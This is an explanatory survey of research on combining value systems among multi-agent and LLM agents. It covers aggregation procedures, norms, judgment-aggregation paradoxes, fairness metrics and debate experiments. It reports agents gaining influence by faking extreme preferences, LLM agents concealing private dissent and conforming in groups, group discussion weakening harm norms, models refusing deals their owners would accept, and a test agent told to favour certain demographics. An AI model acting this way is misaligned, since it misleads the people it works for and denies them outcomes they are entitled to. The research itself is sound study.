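This formula gives more influence to agents with one-sided priorities. With two values, an agent that splits its weight 90 to 10 pulls the group's weights about 13 times as hard as one that splits it evenly. An agent with moderate views could therefore gain influence by pretending to have extreme ones, as long as it stays within its neighbours' limits.

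The procedure can also give a group a value system outside some members' limits, which is not supposed to happen. It compares neighbours' current positions, not each agent's position with its starting point. Suppose five agents differ only in one safety score, starting at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each has a limit of 1.5. Each agent is close enough to the next to form a link, and the whole group can converge on 3. The first and last agents have then moved by 2, further than they agreed to. A final check against each agent's original value system would catch this.

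### Results for Dutch residents and European countries

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on the Dutch energy consultation, this time with 876 participants. They gave everyone the same pair of limits, based on how far apart the participants were. The table shows the average distance between members of the same group.

| Limits | Groups | Distance between scores | Distance between weights |
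|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance between participants | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Largest distance | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

Setting the limits at the lower quartile produced 45 groups, one large and many with a single member. The researchers preferred the version with eight groups because it was easier to interpret and had nearly the same range of utilities.

They also compared their results with the single standards produced by Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. The utilitarian standard produced the widest range of utilities, including some very low ones. Under the egalitarian standard, everyone's utility for the scores was between −12.33 and −8 (the maximum is 0), but most people did worse than with the new method.

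The comparison favoured the new method because the researchers measured success with the same utility function that the method maximises, and because several standards can always fit a population at least as well as one. If all 876 people kept their own value systems, everyone would have the maximum utility without having agreed on anything. The comparison therefore shows how much utility people lose under a single standard, but not how many standards a group should have.

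In the European study, the tightest limits produced eleven groups of countries, a limit at the median distance produced two, and one at the upper quartile produced a single group. Of the two groups, one was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mostly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. Both groups gave divorce higher scores than adoption by same-sex couples. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that the religious group scored both issues higher than the permissive group did, but the data for individual countries show the opposite, so they probably swapped the labels.

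### One standard or several

A group can use several standards only if its members can act separately. Delivery agents that choose their own routes can each follow the standard of their own subgroup. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in different areas, if people with similar values live close together. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) also use clusters, to learn the value systems of a society whose members' values differ but show patterns among groups.

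The loading dock needs one schedule, even if its agents have different standards. The Dutch results show how much such differences can leave undecided. Each of the six energy policies was the first or joint first choice of at least one of the eight groups, and becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another.

The groups would then have to vote or bargain, and the outcome would depend on how much say each group had. If votes depended on group size, a large group could outvote the rest every time, and a minority would gain little from having its own standard. If every group had one vote, a single agent with tight limits would count as much as a group of hundreds. Agents could also gain votes by splitting into smaller groups, just as an owner can gain votes by copying an agent.

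Even so, keeping the standards separate can improve a single decision. A merged standard may hide that two groups want opposite things, as the average of friends 1 and 4 does. If the groups stay visible, the dock can apply a welfare function to them or let them take turns.

Groups may drift apart under this method because agents learn only from agents that already resemble them, so a group may never encounter a good argument from outside. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that separation need not be permanent, because agents can keep discovering new neighbours. In their tests, every agent could reach every other agent in each round, but agents in a real network might meet only similar ones. Such open access also weakens the argument that decentralised methods protect sensitive information by sharing it only with a few neighbours. The paper's proposed uses include marketing and election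 campaigns aimed at particular groups, which could deepen the divisions.

### Who chooses the values, the scale and p

Someone has to choose which values to include before anyone can weigh them. The designers of the Dutch consultation picked the five values that residents mentioned most often in their explanations, so the matrix omitted concerns that only a few people raised. In the European study, the researchers chose religiosity and permissiveness to fit the survey questions, and acknowledged that secularism might seem a better opposite to religiosity. They meant the study to illustrate the method, not to describe European values realistically.

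Weights mean little unless every value is scored on a comparable scale. The delivery agent in the first table gives C a utility of 4 and A a utility of 2. If a designer tripled all the punctuality scores, so that they were out of 30 instead of 10, A would beat C by 6 to 4.8, although the agent's weights and opinions had not changed.

Small differences in weights can also change a decision. The same agent chooses B if punctuality has a weight of 0.89, but A if the weight is 0.91. Abia and colleagues therefore propose measuring the distance between value systems by the decisions they lead to, a principle they call minimal decision divergence. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues cite this principle to support their limits, but those limits apply to scores and weights, not decisions. Comparing decisions is most practical when there are few options, as at the dock.

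The choice of p can decide the outcome, as it did for religiosity and permissiveness. Abia and colleagues leave the choice to the decision-maker, who might pick a low p to reduce the influence of people trying to undermine the process. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the group's standard changes with p before they choose. This helps them understand the options, but it also lets them pick the value that gives the answer they want. A group could prevent this by fixing p and each member's influence before it sees any results, or by publishing the results for several values of p.

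Lera-Leri and colleagues would like to let members choose their own p in future work, but the group would then need a rule for combining those choices. Members could also try to reach agreement through discussion. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025) describes agreement mechanisms as an alternative to aggregation. Abia and colleagues note that discussion can lead to voluntary compromises, but warn that pressure for unanimity can silence dissent. Because many LLM agents conform readily, it would be safer to record their scores and weights before any discussion starts.

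## Ethical standards expressed as rules and arguments

In a value system, a good score on one value can offset a bad score on another. One delivery agent gives schedule A a safety score of 0, yet it would choose A if punctuality had a weight of 0.91. To rule out a dangerous schedule no matter how punctual it is, a group needs a norm, which is a rule that requires, permits or forbids an action in a given situation.

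### Norms as limits on a group's choice

In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) use norms to determine which actions are acceptable. The agent then picks the acceptable action that scores best under its values.

Suppose again that A, B and C are early, midday and late loading times, and that a norm forbids early loading because it wakes the neighbours. The norm rules out A before anybody votes, leaving only B and C. Under the utilitarian sum, the winner changes from A, with 36, to B, with 35. Under plurality voting, the three agents that favoured A now vote for B, which beats C by 5 to 2. C still wins under maximin. The norm also protects the neighbours, whose utilities are not in the table.

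The group also needs a default for actions that no norm mentions. A permissive default accepts any action that no norm forbids, while a restrictive default accepts only actions that a norm expressly permits or requires. If an agent invents a fourth schedule, the group can adopt it at once under a permissive default, but not under a restrictive one until somebody has considered it.

Norms are often easier to check than values. Anyone at the dock can see whether a van loaded before seven, but it takes longer to find out whether the neighbours slept better, and other things may have affected their sleep. But norms are also rigid. If the hauliers switch to silent electric vans, the norm will still exclude schedule A for no good reason, so somebody has to review norms against the values they were meant to serve.

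Norms can also conflict. If a second norm forbids late loading because drivers need rest, and a third forbids midday loading because frozen food would thaw, no schedule is acceptable. Leaving the vans unloaded is also a decision, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the conflict. Sileno and Zurek suggest overriding a norm only for the situation at hand, for example when this prevents enough harm. They don't specify how to choose which norm to override, but the choice has to draw on values, so the weights are needed again here.

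### Following a norm without endorsing it

An agent can obey a group's norm while rejecting what the norm is for. Sileno and Zurek call these separate attitudes following and endorsement.

Whether an agent can follow the group's norms depends on its own rules. In the easiest case, the two sets of rules match exactly. They may also differ without clashing if the group forbids nothing the agent finds acceptable and requires nothing the agent's rules forbid. In the worst case, the group forbids something the agent's rules require.

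Endorsement depends on the agent's values. The agent has a minimum score for each value and strongly accepts a required action that reaches every minimum. It strongly rejects an action that reaches none of them, and weakly accepts anything in between. The delivery agent from the previous section scores B at 9 for safety and 4 for punctuality. If its minimums are 5 and 3, it strongly accepts a norm that requires B. If they are 10 and 5, it strongly rejects that norm, but it can still load at midday every day unless one of its own rules forbids it.

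The middle category is too broad to be much use. With minimums of 5 and 3, the agent would weakly accept a norm requiring A because A is punctual enough, even though A scores 0 for safety. Giving the minimums different weights, or treating some as essential, would help. The framework is a sketch, and Sileno and Zurek haven't tested it on agents.

The distinction is useful because an agent that only follows a norm behaves like one that endorses it while the norm covers the situation and somebody is checking, but the two may act differently when a new case arises. LLM agents' conformity makes endorsement even harder to observe, since agents in YS's experiment kept quiet in the group about policies they opposed in private.

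### Majorities that contradict one another

Applying a norm takes several judgments, and voting on each of them can go wrong. Suppose the dock fines a van if the noise rule applied that day and the van loaded too early. Three agents vote:

| Agent | Did the rule apply? | Did the van load too early? | Fine the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
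| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group of agents can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when every agent is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general version the discursive dilemma.

The group can avoid this problem by voting only on the conclusion, so that the van is not fined, or only on the premises, so that it is. Voting on premises gives the group reasons that it can state and defend, but it can also produce a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit describe workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different one of these, every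 premise passes by 2 to 1, although all three workers reject the sacrifice. This result is hard to defend when only the members' own pay is at stake, but easier when the group owes outsiders an explanation, as it does with a fine.

Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose each of three agents judges each premise independently and is right 70 percent of the time. If the van broke the rule, voting on the premises leads to a fine 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for voting on the conclusion. But if only one premise is true, voting on the premises leads to a wrongful fine 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for voting on the conclusion. A group that mainly wants to avoid punishing the innocent should therefore vote on the conclusion.

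### Why no voting rule solves the problem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider groups of two or more members that judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They ask for a procedure that meets these conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
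- It ignores who holds which view (anonymity).
- It treats all claims alike, and the group's view on a claim depends only on the members' views on that claim (systematicity).
- The group's views are also complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

No procedure meets all of them, as the three agents at the dock show. Two agents accept that the rule applied, two that the van loaded early, and two that the van should not pay. Since the procedure's result may depend only on the number of supporters, it has to accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent, because rejecting the third means fining the van, which implies that both premises are true, but the group has rejected them.

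The argument extends to groups of other sizes. In a group of seven agents, three could accept both premises, one only the first, one only the second, and two neither. Each of the same three claims then has four supporters. In a group with an even number of agents, half could accept both premises and half neither. Fining the van and not fining it then have equal support, so the group must accept both or reject both.

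The result resembles Arrow's theorem. In a companion paper also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare it with established results about preferences. As with Arrow's theorem, a group can avoid the impossibility by relaxing at least one of the result's conditions.

Voting on premises gives up systematicity, because the votes on the conclusion no longer count. The group must also agree on which claims are premises, which isn't always obvious, and whoever chooses them may be able to determine the outcome. Letting one member settle contradictions gives up anonymity. A third option is to accept only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of the members support, where k is the number of claims. This guarantees consistency but leaves some questions open. For the two premises and the conclusion, the threshold is more than two thirds, so at least five of the seven delivery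 agents must agree.

Ordinary majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of agents can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The agent in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group ends up with that agent's views, which are consistent. Discussion may produce such an order, but among LLM agents it may do so through conformity.

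The dilemma can also arise over a series of votes. List and Pettit's example is a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. A group of agents that votes on questions as they arise can likewise contradict its earlier decisions, so it should check each new decision against them.

### The Jiminy advisor

Voting on premises still reduces each member's reasons to a yes or a no. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) reject majority rule for moral questions and have a program compare the reasons. The program advises a device on behalf of its stakeholders, the people and organisations that the device's behaviour affects. Stakeholders can't answer questions in real time, so each supplies norms in advance. Each norm defines what something counts as, states an obligation or permits an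 exception.

The program works in stages:

1. It checks whether any norm applies. If none does, the device decides as usual.
2. If one of the available actions is acceptable under every stakeholder's norms, it recommends that action.
3. Otherwise it builds arguments, each of which starts from facts and applies norms until it reaches a conclusion.
4. It works out which arguments defeat which. A fact defeats an obligation that conflicts with it, and so does a permission, because permissions encode exceptions.
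5. It looks for sets of arguments that can stand together. No member of such a set defeats another, and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier version that includes a small conflict. A smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police.

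| Source | Argument |
|---|---|
| The law | A minor smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour, so call the police. |
| The parents | Bad behaviour is a matter for parents. Once they know, don't call the police. |
| The manufacturer | Protect customers' privacy, so don't call the police unless the law requires it. |
| The teenager | Medical use doesn't count as illegal, so the legal argument doesn't apply. |
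| The home's sensors | The smoking is recreational. |

No argument defeats the sensors' argument, so it stands, and it defeats the teenager's. The legal argument therefore survives, but it conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer. The sensors' argument can stand together with either the legal argument or the arguments of both the parents and the manufacturer.

The 2019 version breaks the tie by ranking the values behind the arguments, with legality first and responsibility second. One set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The set with the law's argument wins because it contains legality, so the home calls the police, even though two of the three stakeholders oppose this. If responsibility had ranked above legality, the parents and the manufacturer would have won. Liao and colleagues also describe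 another way to compare sets of values, which leaves the two sides tied.

Facts can make the ranking unnecessary. If the smoking had been for a medical purpose, the teenager's argument would have defeated the law's, leaving no argument against those of the parents and the manufacturer.

The 2023 version has no fixed ranking of values or stakeholders. If the stakeholders' separate arguments don't settle a dilemma, the program combines their norms, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder would reach alone. In one example, a smart speaker's manufacturer supplies the norm that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law supplies the norm that such businesses must comply with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Together, these norms oblige the manufacturer to comply, which counts against its own norm that the speaker should collect data without permission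 when it detects a serious danger. As a last resort, the program gives some stakeholders priority, using rules that depend on the situation. For instance, the law might override everyone else when lives are at risk.

Such a system can explain a decision by listing the arguments it accepted and what defeated the others. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which considers Jiminy as an adviser for agents that learn from rewards, also lists this as an advantage. But the stakeholders have to foresee every sensitive situation, and some dilemmas will still end in a tie. Whoever chooses the stakeholders and writes the priority rules also has a lot of power. Liao and colleagues address this partly by letting stakeholders inspect each other's norms.

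### Agents that learn norms

Norms can also emerge from agents' behaviour without anybody writing them down. Agents may then copy a common practice that exploits some agents. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) tried to prevent this with Rawls's maximin principle.

RAWL·E agents forage for berries on a grid in groups of four. Each can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

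After each action, an agent checks whether the well-being of the worst-off member has risen. If it has, the agent gets an extra reward of 0.4. If the agent could have raised it but did something else, it loses 0.4. A separate module records which behaviours the agent repeats and how much reward they bring. A behaviour becomes a norm once 90 percent of agents have adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. In one norm that emerged, an agent with high health and some berries throws a berry when a neighbour is doing badly.

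Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learning agents, which also got a reward for throwing berries but had no maximin rule. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs of the allotment scenario. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The Gini index runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
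|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the worst-off agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The gain for the worst-off agent is unsurprising because the agents were rewarded for it. The rise in total well-being is more interesting because it suggests that helping the worst-off agent didn't leave the group worse off overall. The two types of agent showed no statistically significant difference in the number of berries eaten by the worst-off agent or by the group, and the gain in survival was negligible. They also differed less in the scenario with tall and short agents.

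Each agent could see exactly how well the others were doing, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. The maximin rule also isn't a limit in Sileno and Zurek's sense, because an agent may still gain by eating while another starves. Eating a berry earns 0.8, twice the penalty for failing to help. Woodgate and colleagues suggest combining such rewards with explicit bans on unethical outcomes.

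### Moral judgment in groups of LLM agents

LLM agents can discuss a moral question in plain language, without formal norms or numerical rewards, but discussion can change the standard they apply. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Agents judged moral dilemmas either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment, and then each agent reflected privately. The agents rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good on a scale from 1 to 7.

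Agents gave higher ratings after discussion than when judging alone. Across all the dilemmas, the shift was 0.31 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.4 times as high. The shift came from personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. In these dilemmas the shift was 0.59, or odds about 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves several. Groups of two and groups of three did not differ significantly.

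The size of the shift depended on the model:

| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |

With GPT-4.1, the shift was significant only in groups of three.

Human groups also become more utilitarian, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The reason in LLM groups is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that the agents became more impartial overall, giving everyone's welfare more equal weight. But in their estimates for individual models, impartiality fell significantly in three of the six and rose significantly in none. Willingness to harm one person to benefit others rose in five of the six. A greater willingness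 to harm is the more worrying explanation, because it would mean that discussion weakens the norm against harming people.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study didn't include groups with mixed models or an assigned dissenter, so newer models or more varied groups might behave differently. If a norm must hold, having ordinary code remove the forbidden options before the discussion starts is safer than relying on the agents to follow the norm.

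### Training agents to negotiate

Discussion might work better if agents practiced it. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 dilemmas written by Gemini 3 Pro. In one, a hospital's last ventilator could go to either a young parent or an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. The model negotiated with a frozen copy of itself, and the two had opposing goals, such as cutting costs and raising quality.

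The agents had up to seven turns to agree on a concrete plan, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had. The trained copy then wrote up the solution, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failure to agree scored 0. The model held eight negotiations over each dilemma, and training made its moves from the negotiations that scored above average more likely. The training adjusted what the model wrote during the negotiation, not how it summarised the result.

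For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-14B toward the same ideal without negotiation. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers on 100 new conflicts. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose the first model in each pair, excluding cases where its choice changed with the order of the answers.

| Comparison | Better at resolving the conflict (%) | Closer to Collective Agency (%) |
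|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation vs original | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Trained alone vs original | 41.8 | 58.0 |
| Trained by negotiation vs trained alone | 72.8 | 51.4 |

Training a model alone brought it closer to the ideal but made it worse at settling conflicts, while negotiation training improved both. Negotiation training also cut the average negotiation from 2.07 rounds to 1.64. On open-ended questions without a conflict, however, the model trained alone came closer to the ideal than the one trained through negotiation.

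Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. Their scoring encourages this, because an agent that rightly refuses a bad deal gets the same zero as one that is merely stubborn. In one test, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's goal is to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model's solution is to guide the client toward confessing voluntarily, which satisfies both agents if the client agrees but leaves the dilemma unresolved if the client refuses. The study also involved only two agents at a time, and no people evaluated the results.

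### Does an agreed standard have authority?

When people agree on a rule, each of them can have a reason to obey it because they accepted it or at least had a say. Agreement among LLM agents doesn't create such a reason unless the agents are acting for someone who authorised them to agree. Agreement among copies of one model is also weak evidence that a standard is right, since the copies tend to share errors. Anantaprayoon and colleagues themselves recommend using such systems to support decisions, with people responsible for the final choice.

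People disagree about ethics for reasons that argument alone is unlikely to resolve, so a designer who builds in one moral theory, even a correct one, imposes it on everyone who rejects it. Liao and colleagues similarly argue that if only one stakeholder defines what is moral, the others' interests suffer. This suggests collecting people's views and combining them. A vote treats people as equals, and more of them end up living under rules they chose.

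But adding up views can also give bad standards more weight. Some people want to harm others or control their private lives, and a simple total counts those wishes along with the rest. Past majorities accepted grave injustices, and today's may be making similar mistakes. Seth Baum, who studies the ethics and risks of AI, has pointed out that a designer must also decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Each choice can change the result, and a vote can't settle all of them, because someone must decide who may take part before a vote can be held.

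These objections are strongest against a system that continually adds up preferences and acts on the total. They are weaker if people debate and vote on general principles, and if no majority can override basic rights. People with very different beliefs can support a right not to suffer violence, each for their own reasons. But people who agree on a word such as "fairness" may still disagree about what it requires.

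At the dock, LLM agents could draft a norm on early loading, set out the arguments for and against it, and check whether it conflicts with the drivers' rest rules. Their agreement would not bind the neighbours, who would need their own say. Someone would also have to decide how close to the dock a person must live to count as a neighbour.

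## Measuring whether a group's outcomes are fair

A group can follow its own norms and still treat some people worse than others. To check for this, an observer has to score the group's decisions numerically, and the choice of metric can determine which decision looks fairest.

### Inequality indices

The Gini coefficient compares the average gap between members with their average utility. If the utilities run from the lowest, u₍₁₎, to the highest, u₍ₙ₎, and add up to S, it is

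2(1 × u₍₁₎ + 2 × u₍₂₎ + … + n × u₍ₙ₎)/(nS) − (n + 1)/n

Zero means perfect equality. The highest possible value is (n − 1)/n, which means that one member has everything.

Jain's index, which is common in research on computer networks, is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)²/(n(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²))

For a group of n members, the index runs from 1/n, when one member has everything, to 1, when all members have equal shares. If k members share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n.

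Under schedule A, the delivery agents' utilities are 1, 1, 2, 2, 10, 10 and 10. The Gini coefficient is 2 × 197/(7 × 36) − 8/7, or 0.42. Jain's index is 36²/(7 × 310), or 0.60, which is slightly more even than if four agents shared everything equally and the other three got nothing.

| Schedule | Total utility | Gini (lower is more even) | Jain (higher is more even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
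| B | 35 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| C | 32 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

C scores best on both indices, although it has the lowest total. A schedule worth 1 to every agent would get a perfect score on both, even though every agent would be much worse off than under C. An inequality index therefore needs to be paired with a measure of total or minimum benefit.

Both indices also depend on where the utility scale places zero. If the designer added 10 to every utility, A's Gini coefficient would fall to 0.14, lower than B's original score, even though the schedules were the same. An index calculated separately for each day would be identical whether the same two agents came last every day or all seven took turns coming last.

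### Proportionality and envy

When agents divide things among themselves, each agent can judge its share by its own preferences. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, use these standard definitions:

- A division is **proportional** if each of the n members values its share at no less than 1/n of the whole.
- It is **envy-free** if no member prefers another's share to its own.
- It is **envy-free up to one item** if removing a single item from the other member's share would end any envy.

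Suppose three agents divide five pieces of equipment, which they value as follows:

| Item | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Charger | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Scanner | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Trolley | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Agent 1 gets the forklift, agent 2 the charger and scanner, and agent 3 the trolley and ramp. They value their own shares at 4, 8 and 7. Each agent values all the items together at 12, so the division is proportional because each gets at least a third of that value. Agent 1 envies agent 2, whose share it values at 6. Without the charger, agent 1 would value that share at only 3, less than its own 4, so the division is envy-free up to one item.

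Swapping the scanner and the trolley would remove all envy. But the agents would then value their shares at 4, 5 and 5, so agents 2 and 3 would lose and agent 1 would gain nothing. The only other envy-free division, which swaps the charger for the trolley, has the same result. Requiring envy-freeness would therefore rule out every Pareto-efficient division here.

Sometimes no envy-free division exists, as when two agents both want the only forklift. Envy-freeness up to one item is easier to achieve, because agents can take turns picking items. Each agent likes its pick at least as much as anything the others pick later, so it can envy an agent ahead of it in the order only because of that agent's first item.

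None of this helps much with the loading schedule. All seven agents share it, so no agent has a different share to envy. Proportionality is easy to satisfy, since it would only require each agent to get at least a seventh of what its favourite schedule is worth to it, and even A gets that much.

### Representation over repeated decisions

When a group can't split a single decision between its members, it can still satisfy different members over a series of decisions. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) describes how researchers adapted fairness standards for committee elections to repeated votes. Roughly, if two sevenths of the members agree in every round, the outcome should suit at least one of them in two sevenths of the rounds.

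If each agent approves only of its favourite, this means three days of A, two of B and two of C over seven days at the dock. The table compares this rota with two fixed plans.

| Plan for the week | Utility for each agent that favours A | For each that favours B | For each that favours C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every day | 70 | 14 | 7 |
| B every day | 35 | 49 | 21 |
| Proportional rota | 48 | 28 | 21 |

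Only the rota meets the standard. Yet compared with choosing B every day, the rota leaves the agents that favour C no better off, and each agent that favours B loses 21. The standard measures how often a group gets an option it approves of, but not how much it likes the other options.

A rule that protects only groups that agree in every round doesn't protect two agents that agree on weekdays but not at weekends. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) cites work that treats groups with full and partial agreement separately, as well as work on how long a voter can go unrepresented. The order of the rota affects this wait. If the dock's weekly rota is A, A, A, B, B, C, C, the agents that favour C wait five days between turns, but with A, B, C, A, B, C, A, they wait at most three.

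### Gaps between demographic groups

A group's decisions often affect people outside the group. Suppose a team of agents screens 100 men and 100 women for loans, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women would repay.

| Measure | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 50 | 35 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 80 | 80 |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 20 | 20 |
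| Would repay, among those approved | 80 | 57 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Demographic parity compares the approval rates in the first row, and the team fails it by 15 percentage points. Equalized odds compares the second and third rows, where there is no gap. Precision, in the fourth row, differs by 23 points. These results conflict because men and women in the example repay at different rates, so closing one gap would open another. Someone has to decide which error matters most, and a refused applicant who would have repaid may care most about the second row.

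### Measuring the procedure

Procedural measures assess how the group reached its decision. Caiata and colleagues would give each member an equal share of the probability to place on its favourite option. They score a policy by how much of that probability the members can place without putting more on any option than the policy gives it.

If the dock always chooses A, only the three agents that favour it can place their shares, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. Always choosing B or C scores 0.29, so the most unequal of these three schedules scores highest. A random ballot scores a perfect 1, and the lottery that maximises the Nash product scores 0.67.

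This measure doesn't account for how close in value a member's second choice is to its first. In one of Caiata and colleagues' examples, option 1 is worth 1 to the first agent and 0 to the second, while option 2 is worth 0.99 to the first and 1 to the second. Giving both agents equal influence requires choosing between the options by coin flip. Compared with always choosing option 2, this raises the first agent's expected utility by 0.005 and halves the second agent's. Such cases may be rare, since equal influence reduced total benefit and equality only slightly across the paper's 7,776 simulated cases.

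In a discussion, an observer can also count how many turns each agent gets to speak. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulates a jury in which a model picks the next speaker, with a rule that keeps giving turns to Juror 8 even when that juror is in the minority. But an agent can speak without influencing the result. In the dinner-order experiments, the special request nearly always reached the paying assistant but was often missing from the text that assistant was working from. A better test of influence is to rerun the decision without one agent's messages and see whether the result changes.

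The quality of the reasons agents give is harder to quantify. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) borrows two ideas from workplace research: interpersonal fairness (respectful treatment) and informational fairness (clear and honest explanation). After each exchange, one agent rates the other from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether it was polite and whether it explained enough.

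In 120 runs with GPT-4, Binkyte had one agent propose how to split ten tokens and the other accept or refuse. The runs varied the split, the tone, the explanation, and whether the agents were cooperating or competing. The responder almost always refused a 7–3 split. It accepted 6–4 mainly when the proposer was both respectful and clear, and it refused some equal splits because of a rude tone. The split mattered most, accounting for about 70 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of the decisions.

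The responder's prompt included instructions to assess tone and explanation, which accounts for some of this sensitivity. High ratings also don't show that the stated reason was the real one. A polite agent with a plausible explanation could get top ratings for an unfair proposal.

### Asking a language model what is fair

A designer might ask a language model whether an outcome is fair instead of using a formula. Han and colleagues tested this by giving models questions that 150 people had answered. In one question, the respondent is one of four pirates dividing a treasure worth $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This is more than the quarter that proportionality requires, but another pirate may have received more.

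Depending on the model, 55 to 67 percent of answers matched those of the corresponding person. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61 percent, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B did best at 67 percent. People also disagreed with one another, which limits how high these figures could go. The models matched the most common human answer to each question 60 to 82 percent of the time.

Both people and models preferred envy-free divisions to proportional ones, and preferred either to divisions that met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one item. When a share met only a weaker standard, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. An agent this strict could refuse a deal that its owner would have taken.

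The wording of the question also mattered. People called 73 percent of shares acceptable but kept only 31 percent when asked whether to keep or swap them. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, calling 25 percent acceptable but keeping 46 percent. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, although a substantial proportion of people did.

Training two models on the human answers didn't solve the problem. Phi-4-14B improved partly by repeating the most common answer, and Gemma-3-27B got much worse on questions about swapping. The human answers came mostly from the United States and Canada. The scenarios left out need and merit, so they cover only part of what people mean by fairness. Having code compute a measure that people have chosen is safer than letting a model apply its own standard.

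### A debate over hospital resources

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents divide intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent received passages from a philosophical text, such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other was either an ordinary agent or one instructed to favour patients who were white, young, male, wealthy or citizens.

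Each agent proposed and defended an allocation in each of three rounds. The researchers ran 600 debates, covering 50 sets of patients, six ethical frameworks and the two kinds of partner. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Framework | Measure of the allocation |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Needs met, weighted by the chance of survival |
| Rawlsian | Share of needs met for the worst-off patient |
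| Egalitarian | Gini coefficient of nursing hours |
| Libertarian | Variance in the share of needs met |
| Prioritarian | The utilitarian measure, with more weight for poorer patients |
| Care ethics | Needs met, with more weight for vulnerable patients |

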